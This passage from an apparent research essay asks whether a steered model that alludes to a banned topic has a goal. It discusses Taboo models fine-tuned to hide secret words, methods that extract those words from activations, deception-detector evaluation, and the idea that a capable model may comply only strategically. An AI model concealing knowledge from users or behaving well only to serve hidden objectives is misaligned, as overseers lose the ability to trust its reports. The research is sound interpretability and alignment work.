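Holtzman and West can't look into their models for an intention to hint. Experiments with people come closer to excluding one, because the speakers had something to lose by hinting. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006), in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, had speakers describe a shape, such as a triangle, to a partner. The speaker could also see a larger triangle that was hidden from the partner. The speaker only needed to say "the triangle", and saying "the small triangle" revealed that there was a larger one. According to Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, partners could earn extra points by guessing the hidden object, and speakers were told to prevent this. Those instructions made speakers refer to the hidden object *more* often.

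Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011), in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, repeated the experiment with 42 Dutch speakers. An instruction to conceal the hidden shape raised the use of revealing size words from 36% to 52% of descriptions, and of color words from 56% to 69%. Speakers also gave these words a higher pitch than they did when both partners could see everything, and listeners heard them as more prominent. The speakers thus emphasized the words that gave their secret away, even though emphasis is usually a good sign that a speaker wants us to notice something.

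In *Can you keep a secret?* (Liersch and Wardlow Lane, 2012), speakers who were paid to keep the information to themselves revealed it most often, even though their partners used it against them. *Not saying what's on your mind*, a dissertation on the same kind of task, concludes that the best way to avoid mentioning something is not to think about it, much as the decoy word drew Llama 4 away from its secret.

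People and language models produce sentences in very different ways, so these experiments can't show how a steered model works. But they do count against generally inferring that a speaker who gives informative hints intends to inform. According to Damen and colleagues, speakers leak information about the hidden object especially when it is informative, because the contrasts a listener could learn from are also ones the speaker notices.

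### What salience bias predicts

Salience bias predicts that a steered model forbidden to name its topic will mix recognisable and vague references in much the same proportions as it would without the ban. Some readers who don't know the topic will be able to name it from the text, because steering can favor a unique description as well as a vague one. Their success alone doesn't count against salience bias. A stronger objection would be that the ban raises the share of recognisable references among the indirect ones by more than it does in an unsteered model.

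Salience bias also doesn't depend on what the reader knows or needs. If the prompt says that the reader has never been to California, a model trying to make the bridge recognisable should drop an allusion to *Vertigo* and explain more. It should stop hinting once the reader has named the bridge, and it has little reason to start if the prompt says that nobody will read the text. Under salience bias, such information should change the references only as much as it changes an unsteered model's writing about the same subject. This test can miss a goal of just writing about the bridge, whether or not anyone recognises it, because a model with that goal would have no reason to adapt to its reader.

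The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict after a reference succeeds or fails. A model with the goal of making the reader recognise the bridge has less reason to refer to it again after an unmistakable description, and more reason to try something else after a block cuts a description short. Salience bias predicts nearly the reverse. A completed description becomes part of the text the model reads and makes further references more likely, while a blocked description adds nothing to that text and should prompt no new attempt.

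## What deliberate hinting looks like: language models playing Taboo

The stories that leaked a secret word came from models told not to hint at it. To judge whether a steered model's indirect references look like hints, we also need texts from models told to hint. The game Taboo provides these, because one player has to convey a word without saying it.

### The game and the blind guesser

In Taboo, the describer can't use the target word or the related words the card forbids, and the guesser sees only the clues. *Playpen* (2025), an environment in which language models play conversation games, includes an example where the target was "ordinary" and the card forbade "common", "normal" and "plain". The describer's first clue was "Something that is usual or expected", and the guesser answered "norm". The describer then wrote "Not fancy or special", and the guesser found the word.

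Someone who knows the answer would probably accept "usual or expected" as a good clue for "ordinary", though it fits "norm" at least as well. A blind guesser has to choose among thousands of words, so a correct guess is good evidence that the clue singled out the target.

The rate of correct guesses also depends on the guesser. In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) had early chatbots play Taboo with up to three guesses per card. A game scored 100 points for a correct first guess, 50 for a correct second guess, and 33 for a correct third. With GPT-3.5 as the guesser, completed games averaged 72 points when GPT-3.5 also wrote the clues and 94 when GPT-4 wrote them. Since the guesser was the same, the difference probably came from the clues.

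Different guessers can get very different results from the same clues. In the Italian study by Candussio and colleagues, people guessed 95% of the words that other people had described spontaneously, and 85% of those described after some thought. Given the same descriptions, Gemma 3 4B ranked the start of the target word among its ten most likely answers only 10% of the time for the spontaneous ones and 25% for the others. A low success rate can therefore mean that the guesser is weak, even when the hints are good.

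### The same aim under different bans

Candussio and colleagues asked two open models, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to describe the target words on 194 Italian Taboo cards in up to 30 words each, so that someone could guess them. They kept this aim the same throughout but varied the method of keeping out the forbidden words.

In Taboo, the forbidden words on a card are clues to a separate target word. If the target were the Golden Gate Bridge, the card might forbid "San Francisco", "suspension", "red", "bay" and "California", which would rule out the easiest ways to describe the bridge. A user who forbids the model to mention the bridge itself wants it to stop conveying the bridge altogether.

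The researchers tried a written instruction, two decoding blocks and steering. The stricter block ruled out every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word, an average of 469 tokens per card. The other let the model finish each word and made it go back if the word was forbidden. They tried steering only on Gemma. They found the sparse-autoencoder feature most active on each forbidden word and pushed the activations away from the average of these features. Anthropic, by contrast, had strengthened the topic itself in Golden Gate Claude.

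Eight people then guessed the targets of 80 cards from the models' descriptions. The last column of the table shows how often the start of the target was among Gemma's ten most likely answers when it guessed from its own descriptions.

| Method | Gemma's valid descriptions | Correct guesses by people (both models' descriptions) | Target in Gemma's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | not tested | 24.7% |
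| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 23.44% | 11.3% |
| Stricter decoding block | 98.5% | 38.10% (blocks reported together) | 17.5% |
| Block that goes back | 96.4% | 38.10% (blocks reported together) | 17.0% |
| Steering away from forbidden words | 55.7% | 31.03% | 21.1% |

People did best with the blocked descriptions and worst with the prompted ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a block forces the model to use less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a model given the ban in its prompt becomes overcautious and leaves out useful information.

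The human results are based on few descriptions. The percentages represent 15 correct guesses out of 64 for the instruction, 24 out of 63 for the blocks and 9 out of 29 for steering. If prompted and blocked descriptions were equally easy to guess, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Some blocked descriptions also contained the target word, which the prompt did not forbid. gpt-oss-20b used it in 8 to 18% of its descriptions under a block, compared with 2 to 3% under the written ban. If the sample shown to people included these descriptions in proportion, they could explain up to about half of the gap. Separate human results for each model would have helped to settle this, but Candussio and colleagues don't give them.

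Gemma's own descriptions are better evidence, because they contained the target equally often (1.5%) under the written ban and the stricter block. Gemma still guessed the target more easily from the blocked descriptions. So did gpt-oss-20b, which had the target in its top ten for 7.7% of the blocked descriptions and 3.6% of the prompted ones. The steered descriptions did well with Gemma partly because 43% of them contained a forbidden word or a related one. In the human test, they were also at a disadvantage because 45% of them switched from Italian to another language.

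On balance, the kind of ban seems to affect how informative a description is, even when the aim stays the same. A steered model might therefore describe its topic more precisely under a decoding block than under a written ban without having a stronger goal of conveying it.

A model asked to convey a word can also fail badly. Gemma described *semolino*, the Italian for semolina, as a small, hard bump on the skin in one condition and as a salty drop of liquid in another. The researchers judged 25 of 160 descriptions inappropriate in this way. A text may therefore be an attempt at a hint even if no blind guesser can solve it.

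### Models trained to hint

In the Italian study, the aim of conveying the word comes from the prompt. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead trained that aim into the model. They made 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, such as "moon", "dance" or "song".

The researchers gave a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the secret word and had it write training conversations in which an assistant gives creative hints and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. Their instructions called for many kinds of hint, including riddles, word origins, cultural references and contrasts with other things. They checked that the secret word and its variants never appeared in the conversations, so the model in training had to infer the word from the hints, much as a human player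 would.

After training, the "moon" model described itself as "a solitary traveler in the night sky" whose face reflects borrowed light. In the terms used earlier, this is a unique description phrased as a riddle. To test such hints, Cywiński and colleagues used ten different prompts to ask each model for a hint, then gave each reply to a second language model, which made one guess at the secret word. The second model guessed correctly for 54.5% of the hints, and for 19 of the 20 models it guessed correctly from at least one of the ten. When the researchers asked the models directly for the secret word, their replies never contained it.

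In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three new models on "gold", "moon" and "flag". They added examples in which the assistant refuses to reveal the word, and ten times as much unrelated chat. A smaller guesser now named the word from a single hint 42.1% of the time. They also asked each model to think of any word and hint at it. A judge model rated these hints as pointing to the secret word about as clearly as hints from the original Gemma, which was given the word in its prompt.

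Models trained to play Taboo show what indirect reference looks like when hinting is the task, but not that steering would give a model that task. Their training examples contain clues, refusals to say the word, and replies to wrong guesses, so they could learn how a player behaves. Steering toward "moon" strengthens the concept of the moon, but it gives the model no examples of conveying a word to someone who doesn't know it.

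### The word and the game inside the model

Researchers can also find the secret word in the trained models' activations. In their first study, Cywiński and colleagues converted the activations at layer 32 into word probabilities, averaged them over a reply and excluded every word in the reply. The secret was the most likely remaining word in 16.5% of replies and among the top five in 35.0%. With sparse-autoencoder features, the figures were 12.0% and 35.0%. With one guess per reply, both methods did much worse than a model that read the hints.

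The two sources of information worked better together. In the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues showed the guesser a hint along with the most likely words from the model's activations, and its success rate rose from 42.1% to 84.0%. When the words came from the original Gemma's activations instead, the rate fell to 19.4%, so the useful signal must have come from the training.

The word is harder to find when the model isn't hinting. On prompts that demanded the secret, the guesser's accuracy with the same method was only 4%. Cywiński and colleagues think a model can refuse such a request without using the word internally. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reached 21% accuracy with a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

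Still, the secret word can be active before a hint begins. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 Taboo models at the two formatting tokens that open each of the assistant's turns. It looked for groups of similar activations that appeared in the trained model but not in the original. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these groups had the secret word among its four closest words.

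A steered model would also have its topic active at these points, so finding the word doesn't show whether a model has the task of conveying it. A trace of the game itself would be more informative. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for both the word and the game in Taboo versions of four models. They gave a trained model and the original model the same neutral prompt, subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's, and used another model to describe the difference in words.

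For most of the Taboo models, at least some of the resulting descriptions named the secret word. Descriptions from other tokens contained words like "hint" and "secret". Both kinds appeared at tokens before the user's message, where nothing in the text could have suggested a game. So the training seems to have left traces of the task as well as the topic.

The evidence for the task is weaker than the evidence for the word. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the list of expressions that counted as signs of hinting or concealment, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues caution that the results depend on its contents. The method's output also included "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" for models with other secrets. We know of no similar test on a steered model that was forbidden to mention its topic.

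### Telling hints from leaks

Hints and leaks can be compared by how much identifying detail they contain. Researchers have measured this for both, and the results overlap. In the study by Holtzman and West, the models had to keep a word secret, but a guesser could still name it from 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6. In the Italian study, the models were asked to convey their targets under a written ban, and people guessed only 23% of them. The guesser of the stories had up to 20 tries, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a blind guesser can succeed when a model isn't hinting and fail when it is.

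Hints and leaks may differ more clearly in length. The leaking stories averaged about 450 words, and a violin could be one of many objects in them. A Taboo description has at most 30 words, nearly all of them about the target. A fair comparison would give the same guesser hints and leaks of equal length about the same words, but none of these studies includes one.

Adjustment to wrong guesses looks more promising. In one training conversation for the secret word "gold", the user guesses "copper". The assistant replies that copper turns green over time, while the word stands for something more resistant to change. This clue rules out copper and still fits gold. The trained models sometimes give similar replies. When a user guessed "voice", the "song" model described the word as a complete musical piece produced by a voice.

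A reply that takes up the wrong guess isn't necessarily an adjustment, however. Once the word "copper" is in the conversation, any model is more likely to write about copper. An adjusted clue should also make the target easier to distinguish from that particular guess. One way to measure this is to show the clue alone to a blind guesser and calculate

D = log [p(target | clue) / p(wrong guess | clue)]

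D should be higher for clues written after the guess "copper" than for clues written after another wrong guess, such as "diamond". Explicit denials, such as "not copper", should be removed before calculating D, because they would lower the probability of copper without adding information about gold.

None of these studies measures adjustment in this way. Chalamalasetti and colleagues regard an unchanged description after a wrong guess as unhelpful, but their score depends only on whether and how quickly the guesser succeeds. A second guess may be correct even without adjustment, because any additional clue narrows the possibilities. In the *Playpen* game, for example, "Not fancy or special" would have been a reasonable second clue after almost any wrong guess.

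In the Italian study, Candussio and colleagues leave games with several turns to future work. They say people's spontaneous descriptions did better partly because speakers refined them as they went along. But the gap between 95% and 85% is about four descriptions out of 40, too few to show that refinement helped.

An experiment on whether a model adjusts its clues also needs a guesser that can use the new clue. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) tested language models on Concept, a board game about guessing an idea from clues. The models often repeated an answer that the prompt had already marked as wrong, and some of their guesses weren't buildings even though the first clue was "building". With such a guesser, a well-adjusted clue would look no better than a useless one.

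The public transcript of Golden Gate Claude can't fill this gap. The model called its references to orange and fog "hints", but the user already knew the answer and had no reason to make a wrong guess.

Stopping after a correct guess is a less reliable sign of deliberate hinting. A player who wants a word guessed has no reason to go on once the guesser has it, but the Taboo models' training conversations never included a correct guess, and Cywiński and colleagues designed the models not to confirm one. Such a model may well deny that the user is right and offer another clue, even though it was trained to hint.

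## The argument from indirection to a goal, premise by premise

Many people who saw a steered model describe the Golden Gate Bridge when forbidden to name it would conclude that the model was trying to bring up the bridge. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when it is sound to infer a goal from behavior, mostly in animals.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never slide around its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall goes up between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way. James's criterion of mind was the pursuit of ends by a choice of means. By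 this standard, a model that gives up the name and describes the bridge instead looks more like Romeo than the filings.

### The marks of purpose

McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, turned the contrast into a list of four marks of purpose. An animal with a purpose keeps striving when it meets an obstacle and stops only when it reaches its goal. It varies its movements until it gets past the obstacle. Its whole body takes part, which doesn't happen in a reflex. It tends to do better when the same situation comes up again.

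According to Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), Tolman, who studied rats, was the first to recognise that psychologists had to make the concept of purpose testable by experiment. He required only two signs of purpose, persistence and docility (teachability). A review of his *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* points out that even a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can show both.

James knew of an equally awkward case, in which a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog and the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, but one could instead conclude that using varied means to reach the same end is too easy a test of mind. This dispute matters less for a steered model than it might seem, because a goal here means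 only a state that explains the choice of means. Such a state doesn't have to be conscious, and a frog's spinal cord could have one.

Golden Gate Claude shows some of these marks. It was persistent, but it had used most of its indirect phrases before the ban, so it is doubtful that it varied its means. It didn't improve either. If its purpose was to allude to the bridge without losing the game, it got worse over time, going from mentions of fog and sea wind to the bridge's full name.

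The model also showed no sign of stopping once it had referred to the bridge, but this is weaker evidence than it would be in an animal. A rat's hunger fades when it eats. If Anthropic steered the demo as its paper describes, the bridge feature stayed at the same value at every token, however often the model had mentioned the bridge.

### The argument

The argument from indirection to a goal has four premises:

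1. The ban blocks the direct route to the topic, which is to name it.
2. The steered model reaches the topic by other routes.
3. It takes those routes because they reach the topic.
4. No simpler account explains this.

Therefore, the model has the topic as a goal.

Anyone who accepts that the model takes its detours *because* they reach the topic has nearly accepted that it has a goal. The argument therefore depends mostly on establishing that claim and ruling out simpler explanations. However, the premises about the ban and the detours are less secure than they look.

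### Does the ban block the direct route?

A written ban does little to stop a steered model from naming its topic, and Golden Gate Claude kept using the bridge's name despite one. When a model can still use the name, its indirect references are weaker evidence that it is simply taking the best available route to a goal. We would have the same doubt about Romeo if he climbed a wall to reach Juliet when the wall had an open gate.

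An obstacle arguably only has to make the direct route harder, since someone avoiding a toll road has a reason for the detour even though the toll road is open. But then the strength of the evidence depends on how well the ban works. If a model still names the bridge in half of its answers, its descriptions in the other half are weak evidence of what it does when it can't use the name. Blocking the name during decoding comes closer to making it unavailable.

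Under a word ban, even a cooperative writer who needed to refer to the bridge would write "the orange bridge", so the argument is most persuasive for topic bans, which no decoding block can enforce.

The wall between Romeo and Juliet is also outside Romeo, whereas in a steered model the ban and the steering both act on the same activations. The model is more like a smoker who has resolved to quit. When he chews on a pencil, he may be looking for a substitute, or his resolution may have stopped the smoking and left a related habit in place.

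### Does the model reach the topic?

Whether a text reaches the topic depends on what counts as reaching it. If the text must identify the topic, a model that avoids the bridge's name by writing about fog over a bay has either failed to reach its goal or never had one. If any related text counts, the premise is true of almost everything a steered model writes, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the model has a goal, because writing related text doesn't require one.

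On a stricter reading, a text reaches the bridge only if a blind guesser can name the bridge from it. The models that leaked their secret words passed this test fairly often, so some steered models probably would too. The rest of the argument assumes that they do.

### Does it take the detours because they lead there?

*Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), by the psychologist Clark Hull, quotes a good objection from the behaviorist Albert Weiss to inferring purpose from varied means. Nearly every raindrop eventually reaches the ocean. On the way, it may fall from leaf to leaf, seep through soil, and run into a brook and then a river. The drop only ever moves downhill, even though we could call each stage a means to reaching the sea.

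A steered model could reach the bridge in the same way. At each token, steering makes related words more likely. "Orange" leads to "towers" and "towers" to "strait", until the description fits only one bridge. No word has to be chosen because it leads to the bridge.

The raindrop never goes uphill, so if it lands in a hollow, it stays there, even if the sea is just over the ridge. Romeo, however, will walk away from Juliet to fetch a ladder. The best evidence of a goal would therefore be a step whose only connection with the topic is that it leads there. For example, a steered model might ask the user to relax the rule, or propose a quiz about American cities so that the user would name the bridge. Steering toward the bridge doesn't directly favor words like "Could we change the rules?", so salience would be a poor explanation of them.

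Theories of desire make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the simple view that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. On this view, a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter, which is absurd. A better version requires a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring the thing about. On this version the woman doesn't desire to stutter, because she isn't disposed to use other means of stuttering that she learns of. This requirement is close to Tolman's docility. A steered model with a goal should likewise use a new means once it has learned that the means works.

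Beliefs make the premise harder to test, however. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can work out what animals believe from what they do because we are fairly sure what they want. For language models, we are unsure of both beliefs and wants, and many combinations fit the same behavior. A steered model that writes about fog, for example, might want the reader to think of the bridge and wrongly believe that mentioning fog is enough. If we can assume any belief, we can make any text fit some goal.

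Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide good evidence that a language model can do something because of where it leads. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write programs made up of several tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They used the output of 122 attention heads to describe what the model was about to do before it began. Three tokens ahead, the description matched the upcoming code, at least in part, more than 90% of the time. When they inserted the same output into a C++ program, it triggered the same operation in up to 96% of cases, even though the C++ code consisted of different tokens.

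So a language model can have a state that comes before an action and is compatible with various ways of carrying it out, but this doesn't show that a steered model has such a state for mentioning its topic. In the coding experiment, the goal came from the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model maintains it by repeatedly rereading the task. When a steered model is forbidden to mention its topic, the prompt contains the opposite instruction. Steering adds the concept of the bridge at every token, but not the task of mentioning it.

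The transplant test also can't show whether the steered model has a goal. If researchers moved a steering vector for the bridge from an English conversation to a Chinese one, the model would probably write different words about the same bridge, even if the vector only made the bridge more salient. James's test would be more informative, but the coding models did badly on it. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of this size don't reliably keep to their goals when they meet unexpected obstacles.

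### What the end would be

"The model has the topic as a goal" is also incomplete, because a topic isn't something one can achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article makes the same point about a woman who desires tea. She might want to own a cup of tea or to drink one, soon or someday, and different things would satisfy each desire. For a steered model under a word ban, there are at least three candidates for the goal.

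| Possible end | What would serve it under a word ban | When the model should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the name | misspellings, initials, an acrostic, quoting the rule | once it has written the name |
| Making the reader think of the bridge | a description that this reader will recognise | once the reader has recognised it |
| Staying on the subject | anything about the bridge, recognisable or not | never |

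If the model's goal is to write the name, writing "the orange bridge" doesn't advance it, so the indirection that prompted the argument would count against this goal. Golden Gate Claude's habit of using the name while promising not to would fit this goal well, but ordinary models also repeat names from the prompt.

When people call a phrase a hint, they usually mean that its purpose is to make the reader think of the bridge. But a user who types "Don't mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is already thinking of the bridge, so the model would have achieved this goal before writing a word, and hints would add nothing. The goal makes sense only if the model is writing for someone else, or if the goal is to keep the user thinking of the bridge.

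The goal of staying on the subject fits Golden Gate Claude best. It explains why the model kept talking about the bridge to a user who already knew what it meant. But this goal is also the hardest to distinguish from salience bias.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this problem is general. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one can always describe its goal in finer detail. Similarly, a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge may write just as readily about Lisbon's orange suspension bridge. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only shows how well a formal model of an agent fits a system. That seems too strong, since one could test whether the mouse will go for other food and whether the model will write about the Lisbon bridge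 instead. But such tests compare particular goals, and "the topic" is not yet defined precisely enough to be one of them.

### Priming and role-play as simpler accounts

The most obvious rival to the goal explanation is salience bias, which predicts that a model will refer to a banned topic indirectly even if it has no goal. At least two other rival explanations exist, and both depend on the wording of the ban.

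A ban can prime the topic by mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a parallel case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player wants to avoid double-faulting. She believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the belief itself makes her serve that way, so she double-faults.

In unsteered models, bans on a concept had only small effects on texts that didn't name it. This doesn't rule out priming, because the same priming can have a larger effect when steering is added. Suppose that naming the bridge in the prompt adds 0.5 to the log-odds of describing it. An unsteered model that describes the bridge in 0.1% of its answers would then do so in 0.16%, a change too small to notice. A steered model that describes it in 50% of its answers would do so in 62%. The priming is equally strong in both models, but the percentages make it look like an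 effect that occurs only under steering. Comparing changes in log-odds instead would avoid this mistake.

Priming should work just as well if the prompt mentions the bridge without forbidding the topic. Priming can't fully explain Golden Gate Claude's behavior, since the model welcomed the user to the bridge before anyone had mentioned it.

The other rival explanation is role-play. riceissa introduced the ban with "let's play a game", and the model played along. It called the rule a challenge and described the game as "all about avoiding obvious references" to the bridge, which leaves room for less obvious ones. It began the second round by proposing to "have some fun with this icon again", and after its last defeat it wrote a stage direction that had it laughing heartily. In stories and party games, a player who has to avoid a subject usually slips up and teases the others, so a model that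 continues the scene plausibly will do the same.

If this explanation is right, the model might still have had a goal, which was to play an amusing loser. But that goal would have come from the prompt, as it does when a model plays Taboo, and the steering would only have supplied the topic. The role-play explanation predicts that an unsteered model would also tease the user in this game, and that there would be less teasing after a serious request, such as when a user asks the model not to mention the bridge because a friend died there.

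### When the topic disappears

Silence about the topic doesn't rule out a goal any more than hints prove one. The simplest explanation for silence is that the steering is too weak to produce either a goal or a noticeable salience bias. But the model may also have the goal and stay silent because its aim to follow instructions is stronger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman doesn't go to the store for a mango because she would rather stay at home, even though she still craves one.

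The philosopher Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, considers an extreme version, taken from Thomas Nagel, in which a person is greedy and envious but behaves perfectly through a great effort of will. Scanlon thinks the greed still belongs to this person and still matters to what we think of him, even if it never affects what he does.

A model that obeys the ban may still have the goal, and may even be obeying in order to serve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with the wrong objectives may behave well because good behavior is useful to it. For a model steered toward a bridge this is far-fetched, since the model would have to expect some later reward for its silence. Lack of ability is a more likely explanation for the silence. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse in a maze without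 cheese looks the same whether or not it wants cheese. Similarly, a small model that can't produce a good description may look like one with no goal.

An answer that leaves the topic out is still evidence against a goal. Suppose that a steered model with a goal would hint at the topic in 80% of answers and leave it out in 20%, while one without a goal would hint in 60% and leave it out in 40%. If we start with a 10% chance that the model has a goal, a hint raises it to 13% and an answer without one lowers it to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a hint can be weak evidence even when most models with a goal would give one, because models without a goal may often hint too.

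A hidden goal explains nothing if obedience overrides it in every situation and it never shows in any other way.

### Scanlon on desire as directed attention

So far, salience and a goal have been competing explanations. Scanlon's theory of desire makes the contrast less sharp, because it treats salience as part of what a desire is. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, quote the definition from his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A person has a desire in the directed-attention sense if a thought "keeps occurring to him or her in a favorable light", meaning that the person's attention keeps returning to apparent reasons in favor of something.

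Golden Gate Claude easily meets half of the definition, since it mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote. It also presented the bridge favorably. In its last reply to riceissa, it called the bridge "an amazing sight that demands attention", which is worded like a reason for mentioning it.

The artificial cause of this attention wouldn't trouble Scanlon much. He imagines a neuroscientist who makes a person hate certain people by stimulating his brain. If the hatred lasts only a moment, we learn nothing interesting about him from it. If the change is permanent, he has become a worse person, just as if the hatred had arisen naturally. Golden Gate Claude falls between these cases, because the steering affected every reply but Anthropic could remove it without a trace.

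Scanlon would probably still hesitate to attribute a desire to the model. In *Reasons and Passions*, he writes about rational creatures, whose judgments about reasons are connected with what they notice, feel and do. Golden Gate Claude accepted a rule and broke it in the same sentence. People do this too, and Scanlon stresses that they are imperfectly rational, but he also says that a creature with too few of these connections wouldn't have such attitudes at all. Even if the model did have a desire, it might not be the one in the argument. It praised the bridge and recommended driving across it, which suggests a desire for people to visit the bridge rather than a desire to mention it.

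Even then, the desire wouldn't explain the detours. According to Scanlon, directed attention isn't itself a source of motivation. His wife exercises because exercise is good for her health, and her attention to that reason explains only why it motivates her and not him.

Copp and Sobel object that insistent attention isn't enough for a desire. They discuss a man, invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. Suppose he also keeps thinking how pleasant it would be if they were all on. He may still deny any desire to turn them on and ask a doctor to rid him of the thought, and the cause may turn out to be a brain tumor. This is about as close as a human example can come to steering. In their view, the man lacks a rich enough set of dispositions. Someone who wants coffee ice cream looks for it, plans how to get some, notices when a shop has it, and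 eats it.

Copp and Sobel also think Scanlon's theory is too demanding. A baby can want its mother to pick it up long before it has any idea of a reason. So a steered model's failure to understand reasons wouldn't prove that it has no desires. On their view, we should look for the planning and searching that usually come with a desire, as in the example of Romeo's ladder.

### Dennett on prediction

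Daniel Dennett's view is more permissive. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett (1981) holds in *True Believers* that anything whose behavior we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

The strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by attributing desires to it works, at least a little, on surprisingly simple things. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths. This fairly describes how lightning can reach the same end by different means, and it helped the electrician protect a water pump. But saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds no predictive power, because we already knew that it would stay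 there.

Saying that Golden Gate Claude wants to talk about the bridge is more useful than saying that the lectern has a desire, because someone who knew nothing about features could use it to predict what the model would suggest doing with ten dollars. However, they could make the same prediction from the fact that bridge-related text has become more likely. This second explanation takes what Dennett calls the design stance, which predicts behavior from how a system is built to work. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, a LessWrong post, applies both stances to a chatbot's flattery. We can say that the model wants to please the user, or that its training rewarded agreement.

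The intentional stance and the design stance make different predictions when cleverness would help, because the intentional stance assumes a rational agent. A rational agent that wanted to talk about the bridge without losing the game wouldn't use the forbidden names in its promise to avoid them. The design stance predicts the model's behavior better here.

Dennett would therefore probably place Golden Gate Claude closer to a thermostat than to a person. An engineer can connect a thermostat's mechanism to a water tank, and it will then "want" a certain water level. For Dennett, this easy substitution shows how thin the thermostat's beliefs are. Researchers can similarly replace the bridge vector with one for the Eiffel Tower, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and get a model that "wants" to talk about the tower. Dennett also holds that in some degenerate cases there is no fact about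 exactly which desires someone has. There may likewise be no fact about whether a steered model wants to write the bridge's name or to stay on the subject.

Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer, since someone who could calculate every activation in the model would not need to say that it wants anything. Dennett replies by imagining superintelligent Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. By this standard, a steered model has a goal only if its various phrases for the bridge are interchangeable *because* of what they achieve, and so far nobody has shown that they are.

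Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, think that prediction isn't enough and that a goal requires an internal representation of the goal. Steering does put a representation of the bridge into the model, but representing something is different from aiming at it. McDougall noted that we can imagine many actions without the least inclination to perform them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. The coding experiments are some evidence of goals in a modest, functional sense, but the prompt set their tasks.

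### Intrusive thoughts and earworms

An ordinary experience tests these views. A father carrying his baby downstairs may suddenly think of dropping her, and the thought may return every time he takes the stairs. It is insistent, but it appalls him. Scanlon can say that this isn't a desire, because the father never sees dropping her in a favorable light. Dennett can agree, because anyone who predicted that he would drop her would be wrong. The father may even talk about stairs and falls more than other parents do, and someone who heard only that talk could badly misjudge what he wants.

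An earworm is a harder case. A tune keeps running through a woman's head, and she rather likes it. When a colleague asks her to stop humming it, she starts tapping the rhythm on her desk. When he complains about the tapping, she uses a phrase from the lyrics in an email. She has got round two obstacles, and the colleague could name the song from the humming, the tapping or the email. But she may not have noticed the tapping, and would be surprised to hear that she was trying to share the song. Burdman (2025) counts persistence and frequent recurrence among the ways a desire can be strong, but an earworm can have both without being a desire.

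A woman with a song stuck in her head doesn't go out of her way to hear it or share it. If she wanted to hear it, she would put on headphones at lunch, and if she wanted her colleague to hear it, she would send him a link. The song comes out only through things she was already doing. In riceissa's transcript, Golden Gate Claude doesn't go out of its way to mention the bridge either. It never asks for an exception to the rule, and it doesn't announce that it will stop avoiding the bridge until after it has lost. The one time it tries to change the game, it suggests playing with other landmarks.

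## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Golden Gate Claude is no longer available, but researchers could run a better test on a model that anyone can download. Llama 3.3 70B is a good candidate because users can change its activations, and Balsam, McGrath and colleagues released a sparse autoencoder for it in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025). The 8B model would need less compute, but it leaked no secrets in Holtzman and West's experiment, so it might produce too few indirect references to count. The study described here is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

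### The conditions

The study needs about twenty topics, each with a name and at least one description that fits nothing else. For each topic, the researchers write fifty everyday requests unrelated to it, such as a request for a bakery's name. The model answers each in one sentence, which gives about 1,000 answers per condition.

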